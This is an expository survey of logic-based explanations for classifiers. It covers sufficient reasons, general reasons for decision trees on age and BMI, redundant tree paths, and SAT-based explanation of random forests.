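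Gorji and Rubin treat the classifier as undefined on impossible instances, so an explanation has to guarantee the decision only for the possible ones. A reason that guarantees the decision for all instances also guarantees it for the possible ones, so it either remains minimal or can lose some of its conditions. Gorji and Rubin also consider counting the impossible instances as members of the opposite class. That can make reasons longer, because a reason must then include enough conditions to exclude every impossible instance.

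One of their case studies seems to show a conflict between short and general explanations. They trained a decision tree on data from a trial with head-injury patients to predict whether a patient would have a favourable outcome. Age had seven categories, and they encoded each as a separate yes/no variable, with the constraint that exactly one of the seven is true. For one patient they found two reasons:

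- age group 1, motor category 5, pupil category 1
- not age group 6, not age group 7, motor category 5, pupil category 1.

The first has three conditions, and the second has four but applies to more patients. Gorji and Rubin see no basis for preferring either without further assumptions, so they return both.

This conflict comes from the encoding. If age is a single feature with seven values, both reasons use the same three features. The first allows only age group 1 and the second allows groups 1 to 5, so the second covers five times as many possible instances. Condition 1 then removes the narrower reason, so condition 2 is not needed to decide between them.

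Constraints can also produce explanations that are correct but strange. Gorji and Rubin's other case study is a classifier that predicts whether player X has won a finished game of noughts and crosses. In one game, X has filled the top row. If the constraints include the rule that the players take turns, one sufficient reason for the prediction is that three particular squares are empty and a fourth contains an O, with no mention of any square that X occupies. Adding the rules of play also increases the number of reasons for this prediction, from 8 without constraints to 46.

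Cooper and Amgoud designed their coverage test to remove explanations like these. In one of their examples, a classifier gives a positive decision to anyone who is a woman or is pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "is a woman" and "is pregnant" are both minimal reasons. The test discards "is pregnant" because "is a woman" covers every possible instance that "is pregnant" covers, and also covers a woman who is not pregnant.

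In another example, the classifier looks at only one feature, and a constraint makes that feature true exactly when at least k of the other features are true. Every minimal set of other features that forces it to be true is then also a reason. With 21 features in total and k = 10, there are 184,756 such reasons. The coverage test discards them all and keeps the feature that the classifier uses.

A constraint can even make the two measures of redundancy give opposite results. Suppose, in Ji and Darwiche's example, that x₁ and y₁ occur together only with z₁. The term x₁ · y₁ then covers only one possible instance, the one being explained. The three-feature term covers that instance and three more, so the coverage test discards x₁ · y₁ as redundant. Condition 2 still discards the three-feature term, because the constraint doesn't change which features each term uses.

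Coverage doesn't settle every case either. Two different sets of feature values always cover different instances when there are no constraints, but with constraints they may cover the same ones. Cooper and Amgoud give an example with three two-valued features, in which the third is true exactly when the first two are both true. "The first and second are true" and "the third is true" then cover the same instances, and so does the combination of all three conditions. They remove the combination by requiring that no condition can be dropped. Neither of the two remaining explanations contains the other, so Cooper and Amgoud keep one to represent both. Their definition allows either choice, even though one explanation has two conditions and the other has only one.

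The coverage test also takes a lot of computation. A program can find a classical sufficient reason by repeatedly checking whether a set of values guarantees the decision. To confirm that an explanation passes the coverage test, it must also rule out every rival that covers more, which involves checking whether each rival guarantees the decision. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class that complexity theorists believe to be harder.

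They therefore also propose a version that checks only the instances in a dataset. It runs in polynomial time and works even if the classifier can't be written as a formula. However, its explanations may fail outside the dataset, and explanations of opposite decisions may both apply to the same new instance. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a classifier that recognizes mammals. If it classifies a mouse as a mammal because it gives milk to its young, and an eagle as a non-mammal because it lays eggs, then both explanations apply to a platypus.

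## A decision tree on age and body mass index

Blood type has four values, but age and weight are numbers, so a classifier that uses them has infinitely many possible instances. Ji and Darwiche consider general reasons especially valuable for such classifiers. Their example is a decision tree that outputs "yes" or "no" from a patient's age and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. They explain the "yes" for a patient aged 42 with a BMI of 28.

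### Cutting the numbers into intervals

The tree compares age only with 18 and 40, and BMI only with 25, 27 and 30. These thresholds divide age into three intervals, a₁ to a₃, and BMI into four, b₁ to b₄. Each interval includes its lower end but not its upper end. Instead of infinitely many instances there are now 12 cells:

| | BMI below 25 (b₁) | 25 to 27 (b₂) | 27 to 30 (b₃) | 30 and over (b₄) |
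|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 (a₁) | no | no | no | yes |
| 18 to 40 (a₂) | no | no | yes | yes |
| 40 and over (a₃) | no | yes | yes | yes |

With b₃₄ again short for "b₃ or b₄", the class formula for "yes" is

a₁ · b₄ + a₂ · b₃₄ + a₃ · b₂₃₄

Researchers call this step discretisation. It loses no information that the tree uses, because the tree only compares numbers with thresholds. Two BMIs in the same interval lie on the same side of every threshold, so they pass and fail the same tests. Patients in the same cell therefore reach the same leaf. Cuts in other places could lose information. For example, an age band from 15 to 20 would mix patients on both sides of 18, and at a BMI of 28 the younger ones get "no" and the older ones get "yes".

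The intervals don't limit the explanations either. Suppose a condition on the original numbers guarantees "yes" and allows a BMI of 28. It could allow every BMI from 27 up to 30 and still guarantee "yes", because no test in the tree separates them. A weakest condition therefore always consists of whole intervals, so the table and the original tree have the same general sufficient reasons.

### One classical reason and two general ones

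To find the classical reasons, try to drop each of the patient's two values. Without the BMI, what remains is "40 or over", which admits patients with a BMI below 25, who get "no". Without the age, what remains is "BMI from 27 to 30", which admits patients under 18, who also get "no". Both values have to stay, so the only classical reason is the instance itself:

- age ≥ 40 and 27 ≤ BMI < 30.

It covers one of the 12 cells. Its limits on BMI are also misleading, because they come from tests that don't apply to this patient. For patients aged 40 or over, the only BMI threshold that matters is 25. The threshold of 27 matters only between ages 18 and 40, and the threshold of 30 only below age 18. At age 42, a BMI of 26 or 35 would have led to the same decision.

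A general reason can move these limits. Start from the patient's cell and widen the age first. Patients between 18 and 40 with the same BMI also get "yes", but those under 18 don't, so the literal on age can grow to "18 or over". The BMI can then grow upwards without limit, but not downwards, because a patient of 30 with a BMI of 26 gets "no". If the BMI grows first, it can take in everything from 25 upwards, but then the age cannot grow, again because of the 30-year-old with a BMI of 26. The results are

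- age ≥ 18 and BMI ≥ 27
- age ≥ 40 and BMI ≥ 25.

The two reasons cover four and three cells, and together they cover five of the six "yes" cells. As in an earlier example, both use the same two features, which two classical reasons cannot do. Here they show a trade-off between age and BMI. The decision would still be "yes" at an age as low as 18 if the BMI was at least 27, and at a BMI as low as 25 if the age was at least 40.

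We can also learn much more about the rest of the table from the general reasons. The table's 12 cells can be filled in 2,048 ways that give this patient a "yes". The classical reason is the same for 1,344 of them, because it requires only that the patient's row and column each contain a "no". The two general reasons are the same for only 16, because they determine eight of the cells. The other four are three of the cells for patients under 18 and the one for patients between 18 and 40 with a BMI below 25.

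Another weakness of the classical reason is that it depends on how finely the thresholds divide a feature's values. Suppose the tree had one more test, comparing BMI with 29, and both outcomes led to the same decision. No patient's decision would change, but the interval around 28 would shrink to "27 to 29", and the classical reason would cover only that narrower range. The general reasons would not change. This difference matters more for larger classifiers. Darwiche mentions random forests, which combine many decision trees, and reports that discretisation produced features with thousands of values in some of them.

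Every literal in the two general reasons sets a lower limit, but a literal can be any set of intervals, including one with a gap. If the tree gave patients aged 40 or over a "no" only for BMIs from 25 to just under 27, the reason for that age group would allow a BMI "below 25, or 27 and over".

Necessary reasons improve similarly. The classical ones are "age ≥ 40" and "27 ≤ BMI < 30". Ji and Darwiche point out that a BMI of 32 violates the second condition without changing the decision. The general necessary reasons are "age ≥ 18" and "BMI ≥ 25". If the patient's BMI falls below 25 while the age stays the same, the decision is certain to change.

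### The complete reason and the general reason

One formula contains all the classical reasons for a decision, and another contains all the general ones. The complete reason, which Darwiche and Hirth introduced in 2020, is the weakest condition that guarantees the decision and uses only the instance's own values, combined with "and" and "or". Ji and Darwiche's general reason is the weakest such condition that may use any literal true of the instance. Unlike a term, either condition can describe several overlapping boxes at once. For the patient of 42 they are:

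- complete reason: a₃ · b₃
- general reason: a₂₃ · b₃₄ + a₃ · b₂₃₄

The classical sufficient reasons are the prime implicants of the complete reason. The general sufficient reasons are the variable-minimal prime implicants of the general reason.

Joining all the classical sufficient reasons with "or" always produces the complete reason. Joining the general ones produces the general reason for this patient, but produces only part of it in the earlier example with X, Y and Z, where the general reason is the whole class formula. Ji and Darwiche conclude that the general reason may have uses beyond the explanations they extract from it.

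### The selection operator

Ji and Darwiche obtain the general reason from the class formula with an operator based on conditioning. To condition a formula Δ on a value x, replace each literal on that feature with "true" if it allows x and with "false" if it does not. The result, Δ|x, no longer mentions the feature. The operator joins the formula to its conditioned version:

∀̄x · Δ = Δ · (Δ|x)

Applying it once for each of the instance's values, in any order, gives the general reason.

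For the patient of 42, start with the age. Conditioning the class formula on a₃ leaves b₂₃₄, since only the term for patients of 40 or over allows that age. Every "yes" cell already has a BMI of at least 25, so joining b₂₃₄ to the class formula changes nothing. Now take the BMI. Conditioning on b₃ removes the term a₁ · b₄, because b₄ does not allow b₃, and leaves a₂₃. Joining this to the class formula gives

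a₂₃ · (a₁ · b₄ + a₂ · b₃₄ + a₃ · b₂₃₄) = a₂ · b₃₄ + a₃ · b₂₃₄

This covers the same five cells as the general reason above, although it divides them into boxes differently.

An instance satisfies Δ|x exactly when it would be in the class after its value for that feature changed to x. The general reason therefore keeps the members of the class that stay in it no matter which of their values change to those of the explained instance. Ji and Darwiche call the operator a selection operator because it selects some of the instances in the class.

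The "yes" cell for patients under 18 with a BMI of 30 or over fails this test. For a patient of 16 with a BMI of 32, changing the age to the explained patient's 42 keeps the "yes", and so does changing both the age to 42 and the BMI to the explained patient's 28. But changing only the BMI to 28 gives "no", because a "yes" at 16 requires a BMI of at least 30. The other five "yes" cells pass.

Geometrically, changing some or all of one instance's values to another's produces exactly the instances in the smallest box that contains both. An instance therefore satisfies the general reason when this whole box lies inside the class. Any box that contains the 16-year-old with a BMI of 32 and the 42-year-old with a BMI of 28 also contains a 16-year-old with a BMI of 28, whom the tree classifies as "no", so no term can cover both patients and guarantee "yes".

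The complete reason comes from an older, stricter operator, which Darwiche and Marquis introduced in 2021. An instance satisfies the complete reason only if it stays in the class however we change the values on which it differs from the explained instance. A patient of 42 with a BMI of 32 fails this test, because the BMI differs and could change to 20, which gives "no". Of the six "yes" cells, only the explained patient's own cell satisfies the complete reason.

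### Reading the general reason off the tree

Applying the operator directly can take a lot of computation. Each application doubles the formula, so with n features the result can contain 2ⁿ copies of the original. For decision trees, Ji and Darwiche avoid this with a closed form that gives the general reason directly from the tree. It also works for decision graphs, in which several branches may lead to the same node.

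Suppose the tree compares age with 40 first, then compares the age of younger patients with 18, and only then tests the BMI. (Starting with 18 instead would give an equivalent result.) The usual way to write the class formula is to list the paths that end in "yes". The closed form starts from a different version. For each branch, it states that either the instance does not take the branch, or the rest of the branch leads to "yes". All these statements have to be true, so "and" joins them. After simplification, the class formula is

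(a₁₂ + b₂₃₄) · [a₃ + (a₂₃ + b₄) · (a₁₃ + b₃₄)]

The part (a₁₂ + b₂₃₄) means that a patient is under 40 or has a BMI of at least 25. The part (a₂₃ + b₄) means that a patient under 18 must have a BMI of at least 30, and (a₁₃ + b₃₄) means that a patient between 18 and 40 must have a BMI of at least 27.

To get the general reason, replace every literal that is not true of the explained instance with "false". Only two literals here are not true of the patient: a₁₂, "under 40", and b₄, "BMI of 30 or over". Removing them leaves

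b₂₃₄ · [a₃ + a₂₃ · (a₁₃ + b₃₄)]

This formula is true of exactly the five selected cells.

For any decision graph, the rule for the general reason Γ is as follows:

- At a leaf, Γ is "true" if the leaf has the instance's class and "false" if it has another.
- At a test on feature X, let the branches carry the value sets S₁, S₂ and so on, and lead to the nodes T₁, T₂ and so on. Then Γ is the conjunction, over all branches j, of Γ[Tⱼ] + ℓⱼ. If the instance's value of X lies outside Sⱼ, ℓⱼ is the literal "X is not in Sⱼ". Otherwise ℓⱼ is "false".

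Removing literals works only because the class formula is written in the closed form. In the ordinary list of paths, a₁ · b₄ + a₂ · b₃₄ + a₃ · b₂₃₄, the literals a₁, a₂ and b₄ are false for the patient. Removing them leaves only a₃ · b₂₃₄, which covers three cells and omits everyone between 18 and 40.

The difference is that one can always apply the operator separately to the two sides of an "and", but with "or" this is safe only under certain conditions, for example when the two sides share no features. A formula is called or-decomposable if the two sides of every "or" in it share no features. Zhang and Darwiche designed their method for Bayesian network classifiers to produce such formulas.

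A tree with numeric features often tests the same feature more than once on a path, so age can appear on both sides of an "or", as in a₃ + a₂₃ · (a₁₃ + b₃₄). Separate application is still safe here because a₃ implies both of the other age literals. The earlier literal always implies the later ones if each repeated test divides only the values that earlier tests have left possible, because the literal for "not on this branch" covers more values as the set of remaining values shrinks. Darwiche and Ji call this condition the weak test-once property. They illustrate it with a tree for classifying irises that compares petal width with 0.6, then 1.7 and then 1.5 along one path. After the first two comparisons, only widths between 0.6 and 1.7 remain, and the comparison with 1.5 divides them.

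### Extracting the general sufficient reasons

The general reason is now a nested formula. Ji and Darwiche's algorithm turns it into a list of terms by working from the innermost parts outwards and making a list for each part. For an "or", it merges the lists of the two sides. For an "and", it combines each term from one side with each term from the other. If one term in a list is weaker than another, the algorithm deletes the stronger one.

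| Part of the formula | Terms |
|---|---|
| a₁₃ + b₃₄ | a₁₃ and b₃₄ |
| a₂₃ · (a₁₃ + b₃₄) | a₃ and a₂₃ · b₃₄ |
| a₃ + a₂₃ · (a₁₃ + b₃₄) | a₃ and a₂₃ · b₃₄ |
| the whole formula | a₃ · b₂₃₄ and a₂₃ · b₃₄ |

Combining a₂₃ with a₁₃ gives a₃, the only interval the two share. In the final step, a₃ gains the condition b₂₃₄, and b₃₄ stays the same because it already implies b₂₃₄. The last row contains the patient's two general sufficient reasons.

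At every step, the algorithm also removes terms that cannot end up variable-minimal, which keeps the lists short. It must sometimes keep a term that uses more features than another, because the other term may gain features later. In the middle rows, a₃ uses only age, while a₂₃ · b₃₄ uses age and BMI. Later, a₃ gains a condition on BMI and both terms use the same features, so removing a₂₃ · b₃₄ early would have lost a correct explanation. The algorithm therefore removes a term only if at least one of its extra features appears nowhere else in the formula. It keeps a₂₃ · b₃₄ because BMI also appears in b₂₃₄.

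This pruning works because every literal in the general reason is true of the explained instance. Two literals on the same feature always share at least the instance's value, so combining terms never produces a contradiction. Combining terms also never removes a feature.

### Why merging the lists is enough

Finding all prime implicants of a formula usually takes an additional operation called consensus. It combines two terms ℓ₁ · γ₁ and ℓ₂ · γ₂, where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are literals on the same feature, to form (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) · γ₁ · γ₂. The ordinary list of paths in the BMI tree needs consensus because it contains a₂ · b₃₄ and a₃ · b₂₃₄ but not a₂₃ · b₃₄, which appears only when the two are combined on age. Repeating this step over a long list can take a lot of work.

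The closed form makes consensus unnecessary. Each "or" in it has the form ℓ + Γ, where ℓ is a literal on some feature X (or simply "false"), and any literals on X inside Γ are weaker than ℓ. Suppose a term τ guarantees ℓ + Γ but does not guarantee ℓ. Then τ must guarantee Γ, for the following reasons:

1. Since τ does not guarantee ℓ, it allows some value v of X that ℓ excludes.
2. Suppose some instance satisfied τ but not Γ. It would have to satisfy ℓ, so all the literals on X inside Γ would be true of it.
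3. Change its value of X to v. The new instance still satisfies τ but no longer satisfies ℓ. The change can only make literals inside Γ false, and Γ contains no negations, so Γ is still false.
4. The new instance satisfies τ but neither ℓ nor Γ, which contradicts the assumption that τ guarantees ℓ + Γ.

Every term that guarantees the "or" therefore guarantees one of its sides, so merging the two lists leaves out none of these terms. This fails for the list of paths, because a₂₃ · b₃₄ guarantees the class without guaranteeing any single path.

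General necessary reasons do need an extra rule. Written as clauses, the patient's general reason is b₂₃₄, a₂₃ and a₁₃ + b₃₄. The last two together imply a₃ + b₃₄, which is stronger than a₁₃ + b₃₄ but is not in the list. To find such clauses, Ji and Darwiche extend resolution, a standard rule of logic, to features with more than two values. The algorithm can discard clauses that are not variable-minimal as it runs, which here leaves only a₂₃ and b₂₃₄.

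### What is fast and what is not

Writing down the general reason takes time proportional to the size of the tree or graph, because the closed form handles each branch once. Extracting the terms can take much longer, because their number can grow exponentially. Each "and" combines two lists of terms into one that can be as long as the product of their lengths.

For example, a decision graph for 20 pairs of true-or-false features might give "yes" if at least one feature in every pair is true. Such a graph needs only 40 tests. If all 40 features are true, the general reason consists of 20 short brackets joined by "and". Each sufficient reason contains one feature from each pair, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, of them. There are only 20 necessary reasons, one for each pair.

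*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) argues that a single reason may be of little use when there are so many. It proposes asking which features belong to every sufficient reason and which belong to at least one. In the example with pairs, every feature belongs to some reasons but none belongs to all. For the 42-year-old patient, both age and BMI belong to every reason. The answers are the same for classical and general sufficient reasons because the two kinds use the same sets of features.

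Finding just one reason with few features is also hard. Darwiche and Ji cite a proof that deciding whether a decision tree has a sufficient reason with at most k values for a given decision is NP-complete. The same is true of general sufficient reasons with at most k features, again because the sets of features are the same. Necessary reasons are easier to list for a decision tree. Darwiche and Ji prove that a decision has no more classical necessary reasons than the tree has leaves with a different class. The BMI tree has three "no" leaves, and the patient's decision has two classical necessary reasons.

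Ji and Darwiche's 2023 paper proves that the closed form and the algorithms are correct, but it reports no experiments. In their 2026 paper, they applied the closed forms to random forests, after converting the forests into suitable decision graphs. In a forest trained on the "iris" data set, which has four features, each decision had one classical sufficient reason on average, and finding it took about a ten-thousandth of a second. In a forest for "ionosphere", which has 34 features, each decision had 761 on average, and listing them took 77 seconds. They also timed the search for the shortest general necessary reasons, but their experiments did not include general sufficient reasons.

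## A decision tree path that contains an unnecessary test

People often treat a decision tree as its own explanation. Each input follows one path from the root to a leaf, and the tests on that path look like the reason for the decision. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) write in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that researchers have taken this view for granted for at least two decades, and that it is the basis for recent proposals to use trees in high-risk settings.

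A path does guarantee its decision, so it is an implicant of the class formula. But it may contain conditions that the guarantee doesn't need. Ji and Darwiche give an example with four features. The features x₁ and x₂ have three values each, and x₃ and x₄ have two. An instance with the value 1 for every feature gets the decision "yes" by a path with the conditions

- x₁ ∈ {1, 2}, x₂ ∈ {1, 2}, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1.

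The first three conditions already guarantee "yes". The path also tests x₄, but the decision would be the same if x₄ had its other value.

A small textbook tree that Izza and colleagues reproduce shows how a path can contain an unnecessary test. The tree predicts whether a user will read or skip a post. The user skips all long posts and reads short ones that start a new thread. The user reads a short follow-up only if the author is known. A short follow-up by a known author goes through three tests, on length, thread and author. But the user would also read a short post by a known author in a new thread, so the thread makes no difference to the prediction. The tree tests the thread of every short post because the thread matters when the author is unknown.

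### Shortening a path

Izza and colleagues call the shortened version an abductive path explanation. For each feature i on a path, let Sᵢ be the set of values that the path allows. If the path tests a feature more than once, Sᵢ contains only the values that pass all of those tests. An abductive path explanation is a set Z of features on the path such that

1. the conditions xᵢ ∈ Sᵢ, for all i in Z, guarantee the path's class, and
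2. no strict subset of Z is enough for this.

A path is redundant if it tests a feature that such an explanation leaves out.

We can find an explanation by comparing the path with every path that leads to a different class. Any two paths in a tree conflict on at least one feature, meaning that they allow no common value for it. A set of features is sufficient exactly when it includes at least one conflicting feature for each of these paths. In the example of the posts, two paths lead to "skip". The path for long posts conflicts with ours only on length, and the path for short follow-ups by unknown authors conflicts with ours only on the author. The explanation is therefore "short, and by a known author".

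Path explanations can be more informative than classical reasons because they keep the sets of values from the tree. Izza and colleagues give the example of a tree for data on reoffending, applied to a person aged 25 with two prior offences. The classical reason can only contain these two exact values, while the path explanation is "two or three priors, and 25 or younger". They add that "two or more priors, and 25 or younger" would also guarantee the decision, but leave widening explanations in this way to future work.

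### How common redundant paths are

Izza and colleagues measured redundancy in trees from two learning programs. One of them, Interpretable AI, is meant to produce trees that people can understand. They used it to train trees with a maximum depth of six on 30 public data sets. The trees for 27 of these had redundant paths. In the median tree, about a third of the paths were redundant, and in six trees at least half were. The table gives some results, including the two extremes.

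| Data set | Paths in the tree | Redundant paths | Average share of unnecessary features in a redundant path |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 22 | 86% | 45% |
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 25 | 80% | 33% |
| adult | 42 | 33% | 25% |
| bank | 57 | 5% | 18% |
| pendigits (handwritten digits) | 61 | 0% | – |

The tree for handwritten digits had no redundant paths, and a tree for letters had only one out of 64, probably because these trees have many classes. A test is redundant only if the decision would have been the same without it, which happens less often when neighbouring branches rarely share a class.

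For most data sets, the average share of unnecessary features in a redundant path was between a fifth and a third. On a path with at most six tests, that is one or two features, which a reader might not mind. But in some larger trees, for more complex data, a path had over seven times as many unnecessary features as necessary ones. Izza and colleagues found that allowing deeper trees usually increased the share of redundant paths.

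These figures are from 2022. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) repeats the conclusion that paths can be arbitrarily redundant and cites earlier studies as evidence. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) computes minimal explanations for trees on 20 data sets but does not report how much shorter they are than the paths.

### Why better trees do not solve the problem

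Even a tree built to be as small as possible can have redundant paths. Izza and colleagues examined published trees from programs that search for optimal, sparse trees, and found that between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One of these trees classifies noughts-and-crosses boards. It has a path that tests the centre and the four corners, although two of these five tests are enough. If X holds the top-right and bottom-right corners, the decision is the same whatever the other three squares contain.

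They also prove that for some functions, every decision tree has a path with unnecessary tests. Suppose the decision is "yes" when at least one of m true-or-false features is true. A tree can reach "yes" as soon as one feature tests true, but after each false feature it has to test another. Whatever the order of tests, the longest path to "yes" has m − 1 false features followed by a true one. That last feature alone guarantees the decision, so the other m − 1 tests are unnecessary.

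Marques-Silva concludes that even models considered interpretable need logical explanations, and questions the practical value of searching for optimal interpretable models. This conclusion depends on equating interpretability with short explanations, as Izza and colleagues explicitly do. A small tree still has the advantage that a person can read all of it.

### Reasons that shortening cannot reach

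Shortening a path can remove a condition but cannot change one. In Ji and Darwiche's example with four features, the decision has the general sufficient reason

- x₁ = 1 and x₂ ∈ {1, 2}.

No path explanation in the tree matches it. The path of the explained instance has the condition x₁ ∈ {1, 2}, and shortening the path can only keep both values or remove the condition. If x₁ may be 2, the path needs more than its first two conditions, because some instance with x₁ = 2 meets them and gets "no". If x₁ has to be 1, as it is in the explained instance, the condition on x₃ is unnecessary.

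| Explanation | Features used | Instances covered, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path | 4 | 4 |
| Path without x₄ | 3 | 8 |
| General sufficient reason | 2 | 8 |

The last two cover the same number of instances, but the general sufficient reason uses one fewer feature. Here it allows fewer values of x₁ than the path does, although in earlier examples the advantage of general reasons was allowing more values.

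The same thing can happen on a path that cannot be shortened at all. Suppose that tree 1, the first tree for disease susceptibility, tests age, then weight, then blood type. An underweight patient of 55 or over with type A then follows the path "55 or over, underweight, and type A, B or AB". Every condition is needed:

- Without the age, it would admit patients below 55, who get "no".
- Without the weight, it would admit a patient of normal weight with type AB, who gets "no".
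- Without the blood type, it would admit an underweight patient with type O, who gets "no".

So the path is not redundant by Izza and colleagues' definition. But this patient's weight is irrelevant, because every patient aged 55 or over with type A gets "yes". The path needs the condition on weight only because it also covers type AB. The patient's general sufficient reason is "55 or over, and type A or B".

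Izza and colleagues write that path explanations differ from classical reasons restricted to the path's features only in where the conditions come from. That is true if the path allows just one value for each feature, but it is not true for this patient. They count a test as unnecessary only if it is unnecessary for the whole path, so their measurements understate how often a path contains a test that a particular input doesn't need.

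### One function, two trees

Path explanations can miss reasons even when all features have two values. In Ji and Darwiche's example, the features x, y and z can each be 0 or 1. The tree tests x first. If x is 0, it tests y, and if x is 1, it tests z. The decision is "yes" if the second feature tested is 0 and "no" if it is 1.

None of the tree's four paths can be shortened, so the four path explanations are the paths themselves. The instance with x, y and z all 0 follows the path "x = 0, y = 0", which is one of its classical reasons. Its other classical reason is "y = 0, z = 0", since the decision is then "yes" whatever the value of x. No path in the tree tests both y and z, so this reason cannot be a path explanation.

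Now draw a different tree for the same function. It tests y first, then z, and tests x only if y and z differ. This tree has six paths:

| Path | Decision | Path explanation |
|---|---|---|
| y = 0, z = 0 | yes | y = 0, z = 0 |
| y = 0, z = 1, x = 0 | yes | x = 0, y = 0 |
| y = 0, z = 1, x = 1 | no | x = 1, z = 1 |
| y = 1, z = 0, x = 0 | no | x = 0, y = 1 |
| y = 1, z = 0, x = 1 | yes | x = 1, z = 0 |
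| y = 1, z = 1 | no | y = 1, z = 1 |

Every instance gets the same decision as before, but the instance with three zeros now has the path explanation "y = 0, z = 0" instead of "x = 0, y = 0". The second tree is larger, and four of its six paths are redundant, yet its path explanations include all six prime implicants of the two classes. The first tree has no redundant paths but misses two of these prime implicants. A tree without redundant paths can therefore still leave out some of the reasons for its decisions.

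Ji and Darwiche call path explanations syntactic, because they depend on the tree's structure, and general sufficient reasons semantic, because they depend only on the function that the tree computes. The instance with three zeros therefore has the same two general sufficient reasons under both trees. If a developer retrains or simplifies a tree without changing any decision, the path explanations may still change.

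### The case for path explanations

The dependence on the tree is partly deliberate. Izza and colleagues want an explanation that applies to every input on a path, and they exclude reasons based on features that the path doesn't test. In the tree for noughts and crosses, one path leads to a positive decision when X does not hold the centre but holds the top-left and bottom-left corners. The path's explanation is that X holds those two corners. If X holds all four corners, its hold on the two right-hand corners is also a classical reason for the decision. Izza and colleagues reject that reason because it offers little insight into the other boards on the path, where X may not hold the right-hand corners.

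Path explanations are also easy to check. Their conditions appear on the tree, and a reader can confirm that a test is unnecessary by looking at where its other branches lead. Since they don't depend on a particular instance, one could print an explanation next to each leaf and use it for every input that reaches it. A general sufficient reason may combine conditions from several paths, so checking it can require searching much of the tree.

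A path can be useful even without shortening. *ReasonX* prefers the whole path when some of an input's values are missing, because it describes the route the input took without considering other routes to the same decision.

They also object that sufficient reasons are generally hard to compute, but this objection is weaker for ordinary trees, which test one feature at a time. Izza and colleagues show that finding either one classical reason or one path explanation in such a tree takes polynomial time. Takemura and colleagues listed all of a decision's reasons, meaning every minimal set of test outcomes that guarantees the decision, for single trees of depth six or less. They did this for 100 test inputs from each data set and never exceeded their limit of 100 seconds per input. For trees small enough to read, the choice between the two kinds of explanation therefore depends less on computing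 time than on whether the reader wants to understand the tree or its decisions.

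## Random forests: finding general conditions with Boolean solvers

A random forest combines many decision trees, often a hundred or more, each trained on a different sample of the data. Each tree classifies the input separately, and the forest outputs the class with the most votes. Forests tend to be more accurate than single trees but are much harder to interpret. An input follows one path in each tree, and a single path no longer guarantees the decision because the other trees can outvote that tree. An explanation therefore has to combine conditions from many trees.

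### Why the shortcut for single trees fails

With two classes and three trees, the class formula for "yes" is easy to write: trees 1 and 2 both give "yes", or trees 1 and 3 do, or trees 2 and 3 do. Larger forests need a circuit that counts the votes. The shortcut for single trees, which deletes every literal that is not true of the instance, is safe if the two sides of every "or" share no features. Darwiche points out that a majority circuit may lack this property even if every tree's formula has it.

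A forest of three very small trees shows what goes wrong:

- Tree 1 gives "yes" if the blood type is A.
- Tree 2 gives "yes" if the blood type is B.
- Tree 3 gives "yes" if the patient is 55 or over.

Trees 1 and 2 never both give "yes", so the forest gives "yes" to patients of 55 or over with blood type A or B. For a 60-year-old with type A, this condition is both the general reason and the only general sufficient reason. But "type B" is not true of this patient, so the shortcut deletes it, leaving "55 or over, and type A". This still guarantees the decision, but it is only the classical reason. Keeping type B requires combining the conditions on blood type from different trees before deleting anything, and a large forest has a huge number of such combinations.

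Ji and Darwiche's 2026 paper avoids this problem by converting forests to decision graphs. Checking a classical reason is easy on a decision graph but hard on a forest, so the conversion cannot be fast for every forest unless P equals NP.

### How hard it is to check a reason

Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) proved in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* that checking whether a set of values is a classical reason for a forest's decision is Dᴾ-complete. A problem in Dᴾ combines a question whose "yes" answers have short proofs with a question whose "no" answers have short proofs, and the Dᴾ-complete problems are the hardest of these. Here, the first question is whether every value is needed, and a "yes" is proved by a counterexample for each value, showing that the decision can change if that value is dropped. The second is whether the values guarantee the decision, and a single counterexample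 proves that they do not.

The proof of hardness turns any "or" of n terms into a forest of 2n − 1 trees. Each term becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the term is true and 0 otherwise, and the other n − 1 trees always output 1. If at least one term is true, at least n trees output 1, so the majority vote is 1. If no term is true, n trees output 0, so the vote is 0. The forest therefore computes the original formula, and its classical reasons are prime implicants of that formula. Checking whether a term is a prime implicant of such a formula is already known to be Dᴾ-complete.

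The same result holds for general sufficient reasons. This proof uses only two-valued features, for which the two kinds of reason coincide, so the general kind is at least as hard to check. It is also no harder, because the counterexamples needed besides the guarantee form a short proof. One counterexample is needed for each value that might be added to a literal, and one for each value that might be dropped after narrowing the term to the instance's own values.

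In practice, many of these checks are quick. Izza and Marques-Silva use a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy a formula. They encode the trees and the vote as a formula, fix some of the instance's values, and have the solver search for an instance that shares those values but gets a different decision. If none exists, the fixed values are sufficient.

Their example is a forest of three trees that predicts heart disease:

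- Tree 1 gives "yes" if the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain.
- Tree 2 gives "yes" if circulation is poor and weight is above 75.
- Tree 3 tests circulation first. If it is good, blocked arteries lead to "yes". If it is poor, chest pain does.

A patient with blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70 gets "yes" by two votes to one. The reason is "blocked arteries and chest pain". With these two values, tree 1 always votes "yes", and so does tree 3, whichever way its first test goes. The solver therefore finds no patient with both values and a majority for "no".

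Izza and Marques-Silva tested the method on forests of 100 trees for 32 data sets. For all but three data sets, finding one classical reason took less than a second on average. In 96% of cases, their program was also faster than the sampling-based method for finding anchors.

### Writing many values with two-valued variables

A solver can check a condition with ranges in the same way, by searching the box for a counterexample, but this requires a candidate condition. Finding all the candidates means computing the prime implicants of the class formula, and most programs that do this accept only Boolean variables.

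Choi and colleagues therefore looked for a way to translate features with many values into Boolean variables. Each prime implicant of the Boolean formula must convert back into a condition on the original features without reference to the other prime implicants. They tested three encodings on a feature X with four values and the condition "X is x₁ or x₃", whose only prime implicant is the condition itself.

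| Value of X | Prefix code | Highest-bit codes | One-hot code |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 000 | 000 | 1000 |
| x₂ | 100 | 100 | 0100 |
| x₃ | 110 | 010, 110 | 0010 |
| x₄ | 111 | 001, 011, 101, 111 | 0001 |

Each digit is one Boolean variable. A Boolean term fixes some of the digits and leaves the rest free.

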